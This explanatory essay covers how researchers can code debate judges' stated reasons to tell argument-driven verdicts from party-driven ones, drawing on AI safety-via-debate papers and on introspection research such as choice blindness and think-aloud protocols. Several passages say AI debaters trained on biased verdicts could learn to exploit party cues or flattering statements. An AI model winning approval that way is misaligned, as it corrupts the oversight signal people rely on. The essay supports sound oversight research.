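# Coding judges' stated reasons to infer what drove a debate verdict

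## What a judge's reasons are meant to reveal

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or another AI model, decides which is right. AI safety researchers proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. On political and moral questions, a judge may side with a debater because the arguments were good or because the judge's own camp favors that answer. One way to find out which is to ask judges for their reasons, sort the reasons into categories and count them. The counts show what drove the verdicts only to the extent that the reasons judges give match the causes of their decisions.

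### The procedure and its verdict

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two agents. Each agent states an answer to a question, the two take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and names a winner. Each agent tries to maximize its chance of winning, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Even a judge who knew nothing about passports at the start is left with one small point to settle. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether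 this holds in a given setting.

The verdict matters because developers can train on it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems using debate verdicts. One copy of the model wrote a solution, another criticized it, and a weaker model voted eight times on who should win. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training then strengthens whatever wins votes. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that endorsing a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. Human verdicts can also affect debates that no human judges. Irving and colleagues expected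 human time to run short and suggested training a model to predict what human judges would say and letting it decide most debates. That model would presumably learn the judges' habits along with their good sense.

Researchers already worry about some of those habits. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists idiosyncratic priors, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the things that can cause systematic error in a training signal. A post from the same institute, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, distinguishes noise, which enough sampling can average out, from errors that lean the same way every time. Party loyalty would be the second kind of error, at least among judges from the same party.

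Debate seems able to move people off false beliefs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start from a false general belief about the topic. In the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading to 57.6% after. But those questions had known answers, so the researchers could mark the verdicts. Kenton and colleagues name subjective value judgments among the tasks that have no answer key. When nobody can mark a verdict right or wrong, much of what is left to examine is how the judge reached it.

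The founding papers on debate already discussed how judges' prior beliefs and biases could affect verdicts. Irving and colleagues asked whether any argument would move a judge who already believed a false opening statement, and whether people could be talked out of moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, described debate as an amplifier. It could become less biased if judges correct a bias once someone points it out, but more biased if they happily accept statements that flatter the bias, because debaters would learn to supply such statements. One example they give is in-group bias, the favoring of one's own group.

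### Two judges of a rent-control debate

In an invented example, two debaters argue over whether a city should cap yearly rent increases at 3 percent. The first supports the cap, arguing that it keeps current tenants in their homes. The second opposes it, arguing that landlords will sell their apartments to owner-occupiers, leaving fewer to rent. The second debater also mentions in passing that the Civic Party opposes the cap. Two members of that party, Maria and Tom, read the same transcript. Both vote against the cap and give the same written reason: "Nobody answered the point about landlords selling."

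Maria had no firm view when she started. She noticed that the first debater had two chances to answer the point about sales and talked about hardship both times. A decent reply would have won her vote for the cap.

Learning where his party stood settled Tom's vote. He also read the argument about sales and liked it. But if he had read in the transcript that the Civic Party supported the cap, he would have found the same argument weak and voted the other way.

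The two verdicts are identical as training data, since each is one vote for the second debater. Over thousands of debates, though, judges like Maria reward arguments that an opponent cannot answer, while judges like Tom reward a well-placed mention of the party, so a debater trained on votes like Tom's doesn't need a good argument about housing.

Maria was moved by a substantive consideration, meaning one that rests on the evidence, the arguments or the merits of the answer. Tom was moved by an identity consideration, meaning one that rests on which group a claim, a speaker or the judge belongs to. Both terms can describe either the reasons a judge states or the influences that act on the judge. Tom's stated reason is substantive, but the influence on him was his party. A researcher who had only the two sentences would have to put Tom and Maria in the same category.

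### Where the line blurs

Real cases are less clear-cut than the invented one, in which Tom's loyalty had nothing to do with housing. Suppose that a third judge, Ruth, votes against the cap because she thinks owners should set their own prices, a view most of her party shares. She sincerely believes this and applies the principle even when it hurts her party's friends. Irving and Askell mention research by Graham and colleagues, who argue that people's political views differ because they weigh the same fundamental moral considerations differently. If that is right, verdicts will differ by party even among judges who never think about their party, so a gap between the parties does not by itself show that judges voted out of loyalty.

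Values can also decide a debate openly. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes debates between AI systems on whether free will exists, with an AI adjudicator whose standard the researchers varied. The side that treated free will as a precondition of moral responsibility did badly when judged purely on logic, but won most of the debates with the same general arguments when judged purely on ethics. There were only ten debates in each condition, and the researchers built the system to behave this way, so the result is better read as an illustration than as a finding about judges. Still, it would be odd to call the ethical adjudicator biased, since it applied the standard it was given. Ruth's case resembles this one more than Tom's does, yet a codebook with one box for "party" and one for "arguments" has no obvious place for it.

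A different problem arises when a verdict rests on trust. A judge who knows little about housing might reason that the Civic Party's housing experts have usually been right, so their opposition to the cap counts against it. This isn't irrational; people rely on doctors in the same way. Elasky and colleagues found a version of this problem with AI judges on coding and logic tasks. Debate improved verdicts in three of five model pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to treat the objection as testimony and summarize it.

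They did not study political parties, but the distinction applies there too. The weight testimony deserves depends mostly on how reliable the witness is, so one could ask whether the judge would give the same weight to an equally reliable source outside the party. The answer would show whether the judge is using the party's view as evidence or following the party because it is the party. The test is fair in principle, but it concerns a debate the judge never read, and both kinds of judge would write "I trust the Civic Party on housing" as their reason.

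Prior beliefs raise the same difficulty. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge AI debates on the subject. A skeptic who sides with the skeptical debater may be loyal to fellow skeptics, or may have formed a view by reading a good deal. A researcher who knows a judge's prior belief knows which way the judge leaned at the start, but not why.

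### Three questions about one verdict

Much confusion about stated reasons comes from running together three questions that can have three different answers.

One thing a judge's reasons might reveal is what the judge thought about during the few minutes of reading. Tom may have spent nearly all of that time thinking about landlords and apartments, and a second or two on his party.

A judge's reasons may also be meant to reveal what the judge believes was decisive, which is an opinion about himself. Tom believes that the argument about sales settled the debate, and he would say so again under oath.

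The last is what would have changed the verdict, for example if the transcript were the same but the party had taken the other side, or if the point about sales had received a good reply. Of the three, only this is a causal claim. Saying that party loyalty drove Tom's verdict means that he would have voted differently if the party's position had been different and every argument had stayed the same.

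A judge can think a lot about something that doesn't decide their vote, or be swayed by something they barely think about. Suppose Maria noticed that the argument about sales was her own party's favorite and reread it with extra suspicion for that reason. She thought about the party far more than Tom did, but it didn't decide her vote. A researcher who counted mentions of the party in a record of their thoughts would wrongly conclude that it decided Maria's vote rather than Tom's.

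The causal question has a simple form when researchers can alter the debate. Let P stand for the share of judges who vote against the cap. Then

party effect = P(when the party opposes the cap) − P(when the party supports the cap),

with the arguments the same in both versions. If 70% vote against the cap in one version and 50% in the other, the party effect is 20 percentage points. No judge can read both versions with a fresh mind, so researchers assign the versions at random to different people and compare the groups. The price is that they learn an average. At least 20 judges in 100 would have voted differently, and the figure does not identify them.

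Irving and Askell describe a well-known experiment of this type. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers and randomly gave them white-sounding or African American-sounding names. The name significantly changed the chance of a response. The researchers found this without asking the employers for explanations, and the employers did not know they were taking part.

Even a causal question can lack a single clear answer for one judge. A judge might be ready to vote against the cap because of the argument alone, and equally ready to do so because of the party alone. Changing only one of these would not change the verdict, but it would be strange to say that neither had any influence. A coding scheme that allows one main reason per judge will misdescribe this judge whichever reason the coder picks.

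Judges' stated reasons are worth collecting even if experiments answer the causal question. An experiment needs a new set of judges for every version of the debate, and the researcher has to suspect a factor before altering it. Reasons take little effort to collect and can come with every verdict, and judges sometimes mention factors that nobody thought to vary. Experiments on AI debate have also left much unsettled. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), which used AI judges on subjective questions, leaves open how far a judge's prior beliefs sway its evaluations even when it is told to assess specified qualities of the arguments.

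### Three ways of asking

Researchers collect reasons in three main ways. In one, the think-aloud protocol, judges say their thoughts aloud while reading and the researcher records them. The closest example in AI debate research is *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), in which judges wrote comments to the debaters and gave a probability for each answer at every turn.

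After reaching a verdict, a judge explains it in writing, in their own words. Rahman and colleagues asked for a written justification with each final judgment. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) made it optional, and 242 of their 369 judges wrote something. Coders then sort these justifications using a codebook, a written list of categories and rules for applying them.

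Structured elicitation replaces the blank box with fixed questions, such as how much each factor mattered. Liu and colleagues also asked judges to rate, on a seven-point scale, how much they thought bias had influenced their decision.

Thinking aloud is evidence mainly of what the judge thought about, while justifications and ratings are evidence of what the judge believes was decisive. To infer from either what would have changed the verdict, a researcher has to assume that judges can tell what influenced them. There were doubts about this from the start. Irving and Askell allowed that people may be unable to report reliably the reasoning behind their intuitions about values, and described training AI systems on people's judgments of particular cases rather than on their reasoning. That may work for training, but it doesn't help a researcher find out whether a judge's party affected the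 verdict.

Judges who are sincerely wrong about their reasons are a bigger problem than dishonest ones. Some judges will hide a loyalty that embarrasses them, and anonymity may help with that. But Tom was honest when he said he found an argument strong. He cannot see that he found it strong because it was his party's. Psychologists call an explanation that is built after the decision and wrong about its cause a post hoc rationalization.

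Liu and colleagues give some idea of how judges can fail to notice an influence in an AI debate. They had AI debaters argue over who committed the crime in a detective story, and in most debates they gave one side a rhetorical device such as needless jargon or extra length. On average, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them. Only 30% of judges could identify that side when asked afterwards. This doesn't show that anyone's stated reason was false, since the devices may have made no difference to most of the judges. But a judge who can't say which debater used the device would have trouble reporting that it worked. The detective stories also didn't involve political parties, and people may be better or worse at noticing the pull of their own side. Anyone who codes reasons for a verdict on rent control needs to know how often judges are in Tom's position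 and whether their written reasons reveal it.

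## Experiments in which people misreport why they chose

Psychologists have found many real people who, like the fictional Tom, sincerely give the wrong reason for what they did. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents the classic evidence, reviewing other researchers' experiments and adding several small ones. Nisbett and Wilson claim that people explaining a choice usually infer what would plausibly lead someone to choose that way, rather than observing the cause in their own thinking. This feels like introspection, but an outsider could make much the same inference.

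On this account people can still be right about their reasons, because plausible causes are often real ones. If a stranger hits you, you will know why you dislike him. People give the wrong reason when the real cause is something they wouldn't expect to matter, or when a more respectable cause is available.

### Stockings, detergent and a drowned baby

In the most famous of these experiments, researchers set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a store and asked 52 passersby which pair was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewer asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied it when asked directly whether position might have had an effect.

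In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon," and were later asked to name things such as a detergent. Learning the pairs doubled the average share of students who gave the expected answer (Tide for the detergent question) from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

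About a third of the students said, when asked directly, that the word pairs had probably affected them. But their reports didn't match the real effects. For each target word, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the number whom the pairs had probably influenced. The result ranged from 0, where nobody reported the influence, to 244%, where more than twice as many students reported an influence as had probably been influenced.

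The detergent experiment, like most studies of this kind, also doesn't show which people were influenced. If 10 students in 100 say Tide without the word pairs and 20 in 100 say it with them, about half of those 20 would have said Tide anyway. A student in that half who says he thought of Tide because his mother uses it may be right. Nisbett and Wilson concede that people may often have been right that something else mattered more to them than the factor under study. Similarly, the party effect in the rent-control example shows that some judges followed the party, but not which ones.

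People also give credit to things that had no effect. In one experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The cut made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the description said it made the scene more moving. A debate judge could easily make the same mistake about a vivid anecdote, and a coder would then count the anecdote among the causes of the verdict.

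Of the studies in the review, Goethals and Reckman's most resembles a debate. They first asked high school students what they thought about busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, they put the students into groups of three who agreed with each other and added a fourth student, who was secretly working for the researchers and had prepared persuasive arguments for the other side. Most of the students who had favored busing ended up against it. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions and warned them that their earlier answers were on file. On average, those who had turned against busing remembered opposing it all along, and nobody said that the discussion had changed their mind.

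Asking judges after a debate what they used to think would therefore be unwise. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by recording judges' answers both before and after the debate. The busing study gives no similar fix for reasons, because judges can't record their reasons for a verdict before they reach it.

### What strangers can guess

If people work out their reasons from general knowledge, strangers with the same knowledge should be able to work them out just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a fictitious job application. Women read a long file on a candidate for a counseling job at a crisis center. The researchers varied whether the file described the candidate as attractive, gave her excellent grades, said she had spilled coffee during the interview, and said she had been in a car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader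 rated the candidate on four qualities and was then asked how these facts had affected each rating. Observers who had never seen the file guessed how such facts would affect such ratings.

Different readers saw different versions, so the researchers could calculate how each fact actually changed the average rating. They compared these effects with the readers' reports, and the reports with the observers' guesses. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no such relation.

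| Rating of the candidate | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Likability | −.31 | .89 |

Readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, presumably because everyone has a fair idea of what should count as a sign of intelligence. They did badly on the other three ratings. The observers gave similar answers on all four, and on intelligence they were as accurate as the readers, with a correlation of .98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a correct report is no evidence of self-knowledge unless it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

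A debate researcher could borrow this test by giving people only a short summary of the rent-control debate, telling them that a judge voted against the cap, and asking them to guess what reason the judge will give. If most of them guess that the judge will mention landlords selling, the researcher learns very little from Maria's and Tom's sentences beyond what the summary and the verdict already showed. Maria's sentence would still be true, but the comparison measures how much the researcher learns by asking her.

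### Disputes over the evidence

In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller complained, among other things, that Nisbett and Wilson had put their position in a form that no finding could refute. A wrong report counts as evidence that people can't observe their own thinking, while a right one is attributed to a theory that happened to fit. The comparison with observers was supposed to make the position testable. But Nisbett and Wilson also allowed that people may sometimes be more accurate than observers because they know what they were paying attention to or trying to do, and they didn't count this as access to the process of deciding.

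Smith and Miller also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. A case in the 1977 review illustrates the problem. A psychology professor solved a puzzle by making a hanging cord swing, and said that he had imagined monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson accept that he had the image and that it may have helped, but deny that it was the process by which he solved the puzzle. They don't say what he would have had to report to describe that process.

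Smith and Miller's last complaint was that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. They reported that their own reanalysis of the job-application experiment found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their mental processes. The correlations in the table are imprecise in any case, because each compares averages for only five facts. With five points, the usual formula gives a correlation of .11 a 95% confidence interval from about −.86 to .90. The finding that readers were very poor at explaining their ratings of flexibility is therefore much less secure than it looks. The close match between readers and observers is harder to dismiss, because it appeared for all four ratings.

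Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that a fair test of self-knowledge should ask about what actually drove the choice, either during the choice or right after it. The test should also give people the same cues they had when choosing and be free of outside pressures, such as the wish to look sensible. They argue that the stockings study fails because it asked about the wrong thing. If shoppers examine identical pairs from left to right and switch to each new pair that seems no worse than the last, they will end up with the pair on the far right. "Quality" would be an accurate account of how they chose, because they were comparing quality and position mattered only by setting the order. Newell and Shanks, who credit the argument to Smith and Miller, compare calling position an unconscious influence on the shopper to the odd claim that Thursday unconsciously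 influenced someone who viewed apartments from Monday to Thursday and took the last one.

They add that in later experiments, people predicted their own responses better than observers could. Their wider conclusion, that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions, drew angry replies. Dijksterhuis, van Knippenberg and colleagues (2014) called their perspective dated and accused them of sampling the literature in a biased way.

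The argument about the stockings experiment continues. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy paper, argues that skeptics of introspection have confused the process of deciding with the causes of that process. Introspection might reveal the process without revealing its causes, so failing to name a cause doesn't show that introspection is untrustworthy. It also argues that skeptics wrongly equate introspection with reasoning about oneself or with looking back at a past decision.

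These objections defend the shopper better than they help a researcher who wants to know what caused a verdict. Tom's party made an argument look strong to him, and that apparent strength settled his vote. By Newell and Shanks's standard, he correctly reports the nearer cause. But the researcher is looking for the earlier cause, because that is the one a debater can exploit. Similarly, a storekeeper who wants to sell a particular pair of stockings should put it on the right, even if customers accurately describe their thoughts about quality.

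### Defending a choice one did not make

These experiments cannot show that any particular person's reason was made up, but Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) did so with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*.

The experimenter holds up photographs of two women, and the participant points to the one they find more attractive. The experimenter has hidden a copy of each photograph behind the other. He lays both photographs face down and slides the card hidden behind the chosen one across to the participant, covering the chosen one with his sleeve. The participant picks up the card, which shows the face they turned down, and the experimenter asks why they chose it.

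Each of the 120 participants made 15 choices, and the experimenter swapped the cards in three of them. People noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13%. The figure rose to at most 26% when it included everyone who said afterwards that something had been wrong. People noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. The researchers call this failure "choice blindness".

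Most participants explained a choice they hadn't made. Some of the explanations must have been invented, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said he liked her dark hair. Others reflected the real choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman on the card looked solemn. Many were too vague to assign to either face because they mentioned features both women had, such as a nose.

Johansson and colleagues then had raters score the explanations without knowing which ones followed a swap. The raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. A second study, *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006), tested 80 new participants, who caught 27.5% of the swaps. The researchers encouraged some of them to talk for up to a minute. They then compared 163 explanations of swapped choices with 228 ordinary ones by counting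 words and by latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that measures how similar texts are from the patterns of words in them. They found very few differences.

Invented reasons are probably hard to identify by their wording. Coders sort reasons by content, and the participants who invented reasons talked about ordinary things like eyes and hair. Two coders could agree perfectly that an explanation belongs under "eyes" even though the participant had preferred the other woman's eyes.

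The result doesn't imply that people's explanations for choices they did make are also suspect, though Johansson and colleagues mention this more radical reading. Even if explanations for swapped choices look like ordinary ones, the ordinary ones may still be true. The trick also gives people a reason to look for a face's good points, because they are handed it and told "you chose this". Some participants may have come to prefer the face in their hand, so their explanation could be true of the new preference but false of the original one.

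### Swapped political opinions

*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people would notice changes to their stated political views. During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, the researchers stopped people in two cities and asked how they planned to vote and how far they agreed with 12 statements that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, such as "Gasoline taxes should be increased." While each person filled in the form, the experimenter secretly filled in another one that favored the opposite side. He then stuck the false answers over the real ones and asked the person to justify some of them.

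The 113 people who got this treatment corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 47% of them corrected none. When they corrected one, they said they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one person suspected a trick. People who described themselves as politically engaged or certain of their views were no better at catching the changes. The experimenter then added up the answers with each participant. For 92%, the total put them in the opposite camp from the one they started in, and all of them accepted that result as their own.

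Some participants also changed their voting plans. Ten percent moved from firm support for one coalition to firm support for the other, and 19% went from firm support to undecided. Hall and colleagues report that 48% were open to switching sides, but this figure includes the 12% who were undecided both before and after.

About half of the participants whose voting plans didn't change said they were ignoring the total because of their ideological identity or how they had voted before. This is useful for coding reasons because it suggests people will openly cite their identity, at least when someone shows them a score that conflicts with it. The figure is rough because it comes from the experimenters' notes. We also don't know from this result whether people mention their identity when it inclines them toward the argument they have just read. The researchers deliberately kept attention on the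 issues and away from party labels, whereas a debater can mention the party.

The effect on votes may not hold in every country. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) tried the trick in Argentina and found no change in how people planned to vote. People were less confident about altered answers than about real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the change. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback about their own survey answers made people see themselves as more open to the rival candidate, at least temporarily. Democrats and Republicans were equally susceptible.

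The Argentine result suggests asking judges how confident they are in each reason they give, since a confidence rating might reveal something that the wording doesn't. It would be a weak signal, though, because a hard question can make a judge unsure of a genuine reason.

### A longer interview

Participants in these studies usually had a minute or less to explain their choices. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, asked whether people would do better with help. They repeated the experiment on faces with 30 students. For one of each student's three swapped choices, they added an interview of 17 to 45 minutes, during which the photograph lay face down on the table.

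The interviewer never asked "why," because Petitmengin and her colleagues think this question pushes people into justifying themselves. The interviewer asked the student to go back to the moment the two faces appeared, then asked what happened next, what the student looked at first, and how the student knew the decision was made. If the student drifted into generalities, the interviewer steered them back to that one choice. The student turned over the photograph only at the end.

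Students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) with the interview and 16 of 48 (33%) without it. The researchers counted detection generously, and some of these students identified the swapped photograph only after hearing about the trick and with some hesitation. If we count only those who noticed at once or who immediately named the right photograph around the time of the reveal, the gap is still large, at 17 of 25 (68%) with the interview and 9 of 48 (19%) without it.

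Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people can gain access to their decision processes if someone guides them. But the students may have detected the swaps because they spent half an hour recalling a face while the wrong face was out of sight, which would help anyone remember which woman they had picked. Detecting a swap requires knowing what you chose, but not why. A student might remember looking at the eyes first and still be wrong to think the eyes decided the choice, and the researchers had no way to check. The interviewer also knew which cards were swapped. The researchers reply that the interviewer never suggested anything about the faces, which they could verify from recordings, but an interviewer who didn't know would have been more convincing.

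This style of questioning may be worth copying, even though no one is going to interview thousands of debate judges for half an hour each. A researcher could ask Tom which line of the transcript made him begin to lean against the cap, and what he had just read. If he pointed to the line that mentioned the Civic Party, his answer would be more informative than another sentence about landlords. But he might just as well point to the argument about sales, which he had read in a friendly mood.

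Nisbett and Wilson had allowed for results like these, acknowledging that people might report accurately if someone coached them and interrupted them in the middle of a decision. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, used this passage to argue that their general conclusion went too far, because they had reviewed only certain kinds of thinking. In his own method, he asks people to describe what was in their minds when a beeper sounded, but not to explain why it was there. Ericsson and Simon, the best-known defenders of verbal reports, likewise put most trust in what people say during a task or immediately after it.

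### Moral verdicts without reasons

Many questions that would go to a debate concern right and wrong, and people sometimes hold on to a moral verdict after running out of reasons for it. Haidt, Björklund and Murphy (2000) gave students a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. An interviewer answered each objection with facts from the story. Many students gave up one reason after another but still insisted that the act was wrong. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding and took it as a sign that intuition had produced the verdict and the reasons came later.

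Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) replied that many people don't believe the story. Someone who thinks the siblings will probably suffer for it still has a reason to condemn it, even after an interviewer says they won't. Others think incest is wrong in itself and see no need for a further argument. Once Royzman and colleagues took account of such beliefs, they found very little dumbfounding.

The same misunderstanding could arise with a debate judge. If the first debater answers every objection to the rent cap, but Ruth votes against it because she doesn't believe the debater's figures, a coder might conclude that she had no reason for her verdict. Asking judges which factual claims they accepted would help coders avoid this mistake. Ruth's principle that owners should set their own prices should also count as a reason, even if she can't give a further reason for it.

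### From the laboratory to the debate judge

These experiments don't measure the share of reasons that people make up. The three-quarters of swaps that went unnoticed, for example, is how often people overlooked a switch that a researcher had secretly made, which doesn't happen to debate judges. Nisbett and Wilson also say that they largely picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Such cases can prove that sincere people invent reasons, but they can't show how common this is in ordinary judging.

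There is also reason to expect some judges to do better. Nisbett and Wilson themselves thought that people would report accurately where their training or culture makes clear what should count, especially if they get regular feedback on whether they are following the rules. Their examples were car mechanics and university admissions officers. More recently, Morris and colleagues found evidence that people report accurately when they choose between options with several features.

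The instructions tell debate judges that the better argument should win, but a judge who votes on rent control may never learn whether partisanship influenced the vote. A mechanic who blames the wrong part, by comparison, finds out when the car won't start. The instructions also give every judge an acceptable reason to cite, so two judges can each cite an argument even if only one of them would have voted differently had someone answered it.

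## Think-aloud protocols: recording thoughts while the judge reads

Most of the people in those experiments explained their choices afterward, when someone asked why. In a think-aloud protocol, judges say what they are thinking as they read, without being asked to explain their choice, and the researcher later works out how those thoughts relate to the verdict.

The theory behind the method comes from Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They accept Nisbett and Wilson's argument that people often report their own thinking inaccurately, but they attribute this to researchers asking about information that people had never paid attention to, so people had to guess. Ericsson and Simon argue that people can report what they are paying attention to as they speak.

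### What a judge can put into words

On this theory, short-term memory holds only the few items, perhaps four, that a person attended to most recently, and the person can voice them directly. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head will at some point hold 315, which is 45 times 7, and can say so. But the sum of 3 and 4 comes straight from long-term memory, so there are no intermediate steps to report.

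New items displace old ones in short-term memory, and Ericsson and Simon estimate that storing an item for later takes eight to ten seconds. If Tom thinks about his party for a second or two in the middle of a debate, he may have forgotten the thought by the time he writes his justification, but he could have said it aloud when he had it.

Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalization by how much work comes between the thought and the words. At Level 1 the thought is already in words. Tom reads that landlords will sell, the words "but who'd buy them?" run through his head, and he says them. At Level 2 the thought takes some other form, and the person has to translate it into words. Maria pictures a row of for-sale signs and says "signs all down my street." Translating may slow her down, but it shouldn't change what she thinks next.

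At Level 3 the person has to do something more with the thought, such as filter or explain it. If a researcher asks Ruth to speak up only when a debater offers evidence, she has to check each thought against that instruction. Drivers in one study had a similar task, reporting every traffic hazard they noticed. If the researcher asks Ruth why she distrusts a figure, she has to search for a reason, and the search may produce a thought she wouldn't otherwise have had.

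Delay also makes reports less reliable. Right after a short task, a person can still report some of what was in short-term memory, but after a long one they have to retrieve it and may retrieve the wrong thing. Answers to general questions are even less reliable, because a judge who has read twenty debates and is asked "How did you decide?" can answer from ideas about how people should decide debates, without remembering any of the twenty.

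Ericsson and Simon say that when the instructions don't ask for motives or reasons, protocols generally don't contain them. A researcher who follows their advice not to ask will get grunts, questions and half-sentences, and very few remarks like "I'm voting against the cap because ..." The researcher then has to infer the reasons, as Ericsson and Simon intended, since they thought experimenters rather than participants should theorize about causes.

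### Running the procedure with a debate judge

A think-aloud session begins with instructions to the participant. A script in the University of Edinburgh's *Human Computer Interaction* course material, written for testing a railway company's website, tells participants not to plan or explain what they say and to "act as if you were alone, speaking to yourself." A version for debate judges should leave out any mention of parties or bias, which would reveal what the researcher is looking for.

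Judges next practice thinking aloud. People, especially students, are so used to explaining their thoughts to a listener that Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, recommend simple warm-up tasks, such as multiplying 24 by 36 in one's head. Participants should voice fragments like "carry the 2" and "let's see," and try again if they start explaining how to multiply. For debate judges, it would make sense to add a short practice debate on a non-political subject.

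The judge then reads alone. If the screen shows one speech at a time and the software logs when each appears, the researcher can match every remark to the speech on screen at the time. Judges will fall silent, particularly when the reading gets hard, and need a reminder to keep talking. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), software checked the sound level every 20 seconds and asked quiet participants to say more.

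The researcher doesn't ask the judge "why?", even when a remark makes it tempting. Narrower questions are risky too. Ericsson and Simon point out that a person can say yes to "Did you do X?" without consulting any memory of having done it, so an unprompted mention of X is better evidence. If Tom mutters that his party is against the cap, the researcher learns more than if he agrees, when asked, that he thought of the party's position. The question would also put him on his guard in the next debate, so direct questions can wait until he has judged all the debates.

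After transcribing the recording, the researcher removes the words the judge read aloud from the debate and splits the rest into segments of one thought each. A coder assigns each segment a category and notes which speech was on the screen. Ericsson and Simon also recommend a task analysis, working out in advance which sequences of thought could lead to a given result. A judge could arrive at a vote against the rent cap by waiting for a reply about sales that never comes, by following the party, by applying a principle about property, or by disbelieving the first debater's figures. Each route should produce different remarks in different places.

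### What the timing adds

Suppose the rent-control debate has six speeches, with the first debater giving the odd-numbered ones. The second debater makes the argument about sales in speech 2 and mentions the Civic Party at the end of it. An invented protocol of Tom reading the debate might look like this:

| Speech on screen | What Tom says | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Staying in their homes, okay, sure." | Argument, accepts |
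| 1 | "Sounds like one of theirs, this one." | Identity, speaker |
| 2 | "They'd sell up. Hm. How many, though?" | Argument, doubts |
| 2 | "Right, we're against it." | Identity, party position |
| 2 | "So no cap." | Leaning, against |
| 3 | "Hardship again." | Argument, dismisses |
| 5 | "Still nothing about selling." | Argument, unanswered |

Tom's written reason was that nobody answered the point about landlords selling. That was true by the end of the debate, and he noticed it. But a coder with only the written reason wouldn't know that he said "so no cap" during speech 2, before the first debater had a chance to answer. The missing answer therefore can't be what first turned him against the cap. The coder also wouldn't know that Tom had a sensible doubt about the sales argument and dropped it as soon as he learned where the party stood, or that he had placed the first debater in the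 other camp before anyone mentioned a party.

The timing still doesn't prove that the mention of the party swayed Tom. He had read the argument about sales a few seconds earlier and may have needed that time to be persuaded by it. His early leaning also wasn't a final verdict, since a good reply in speech 3 might have won him back. A researcher could test the party's influence by moving the mention of it to speech 6 for a random half of the judges. If those judges' first leanings tend to come later, the mention is probably producing them.

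Judges can provide some of this information without talking. Turn-by-turn probabilities, like those Michael and colleagues collected, would also have shown Tom's early swing, but not the words "we're against it."

There is some evidence that protocols contain information about a decision that the choice itself lacks. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026), Xie, Jagadish and colleagues had 72 people think aloud before each of 19 choices between risky options. A language model then wrote small programs meant to reproduce each person's choices, working either from the choices alone or from the choices and the protocol together. On ten choices the language model hadn't seen, the programs written with the protocol fitted better on average, and they fitted better for 43 of the 72 people individually.

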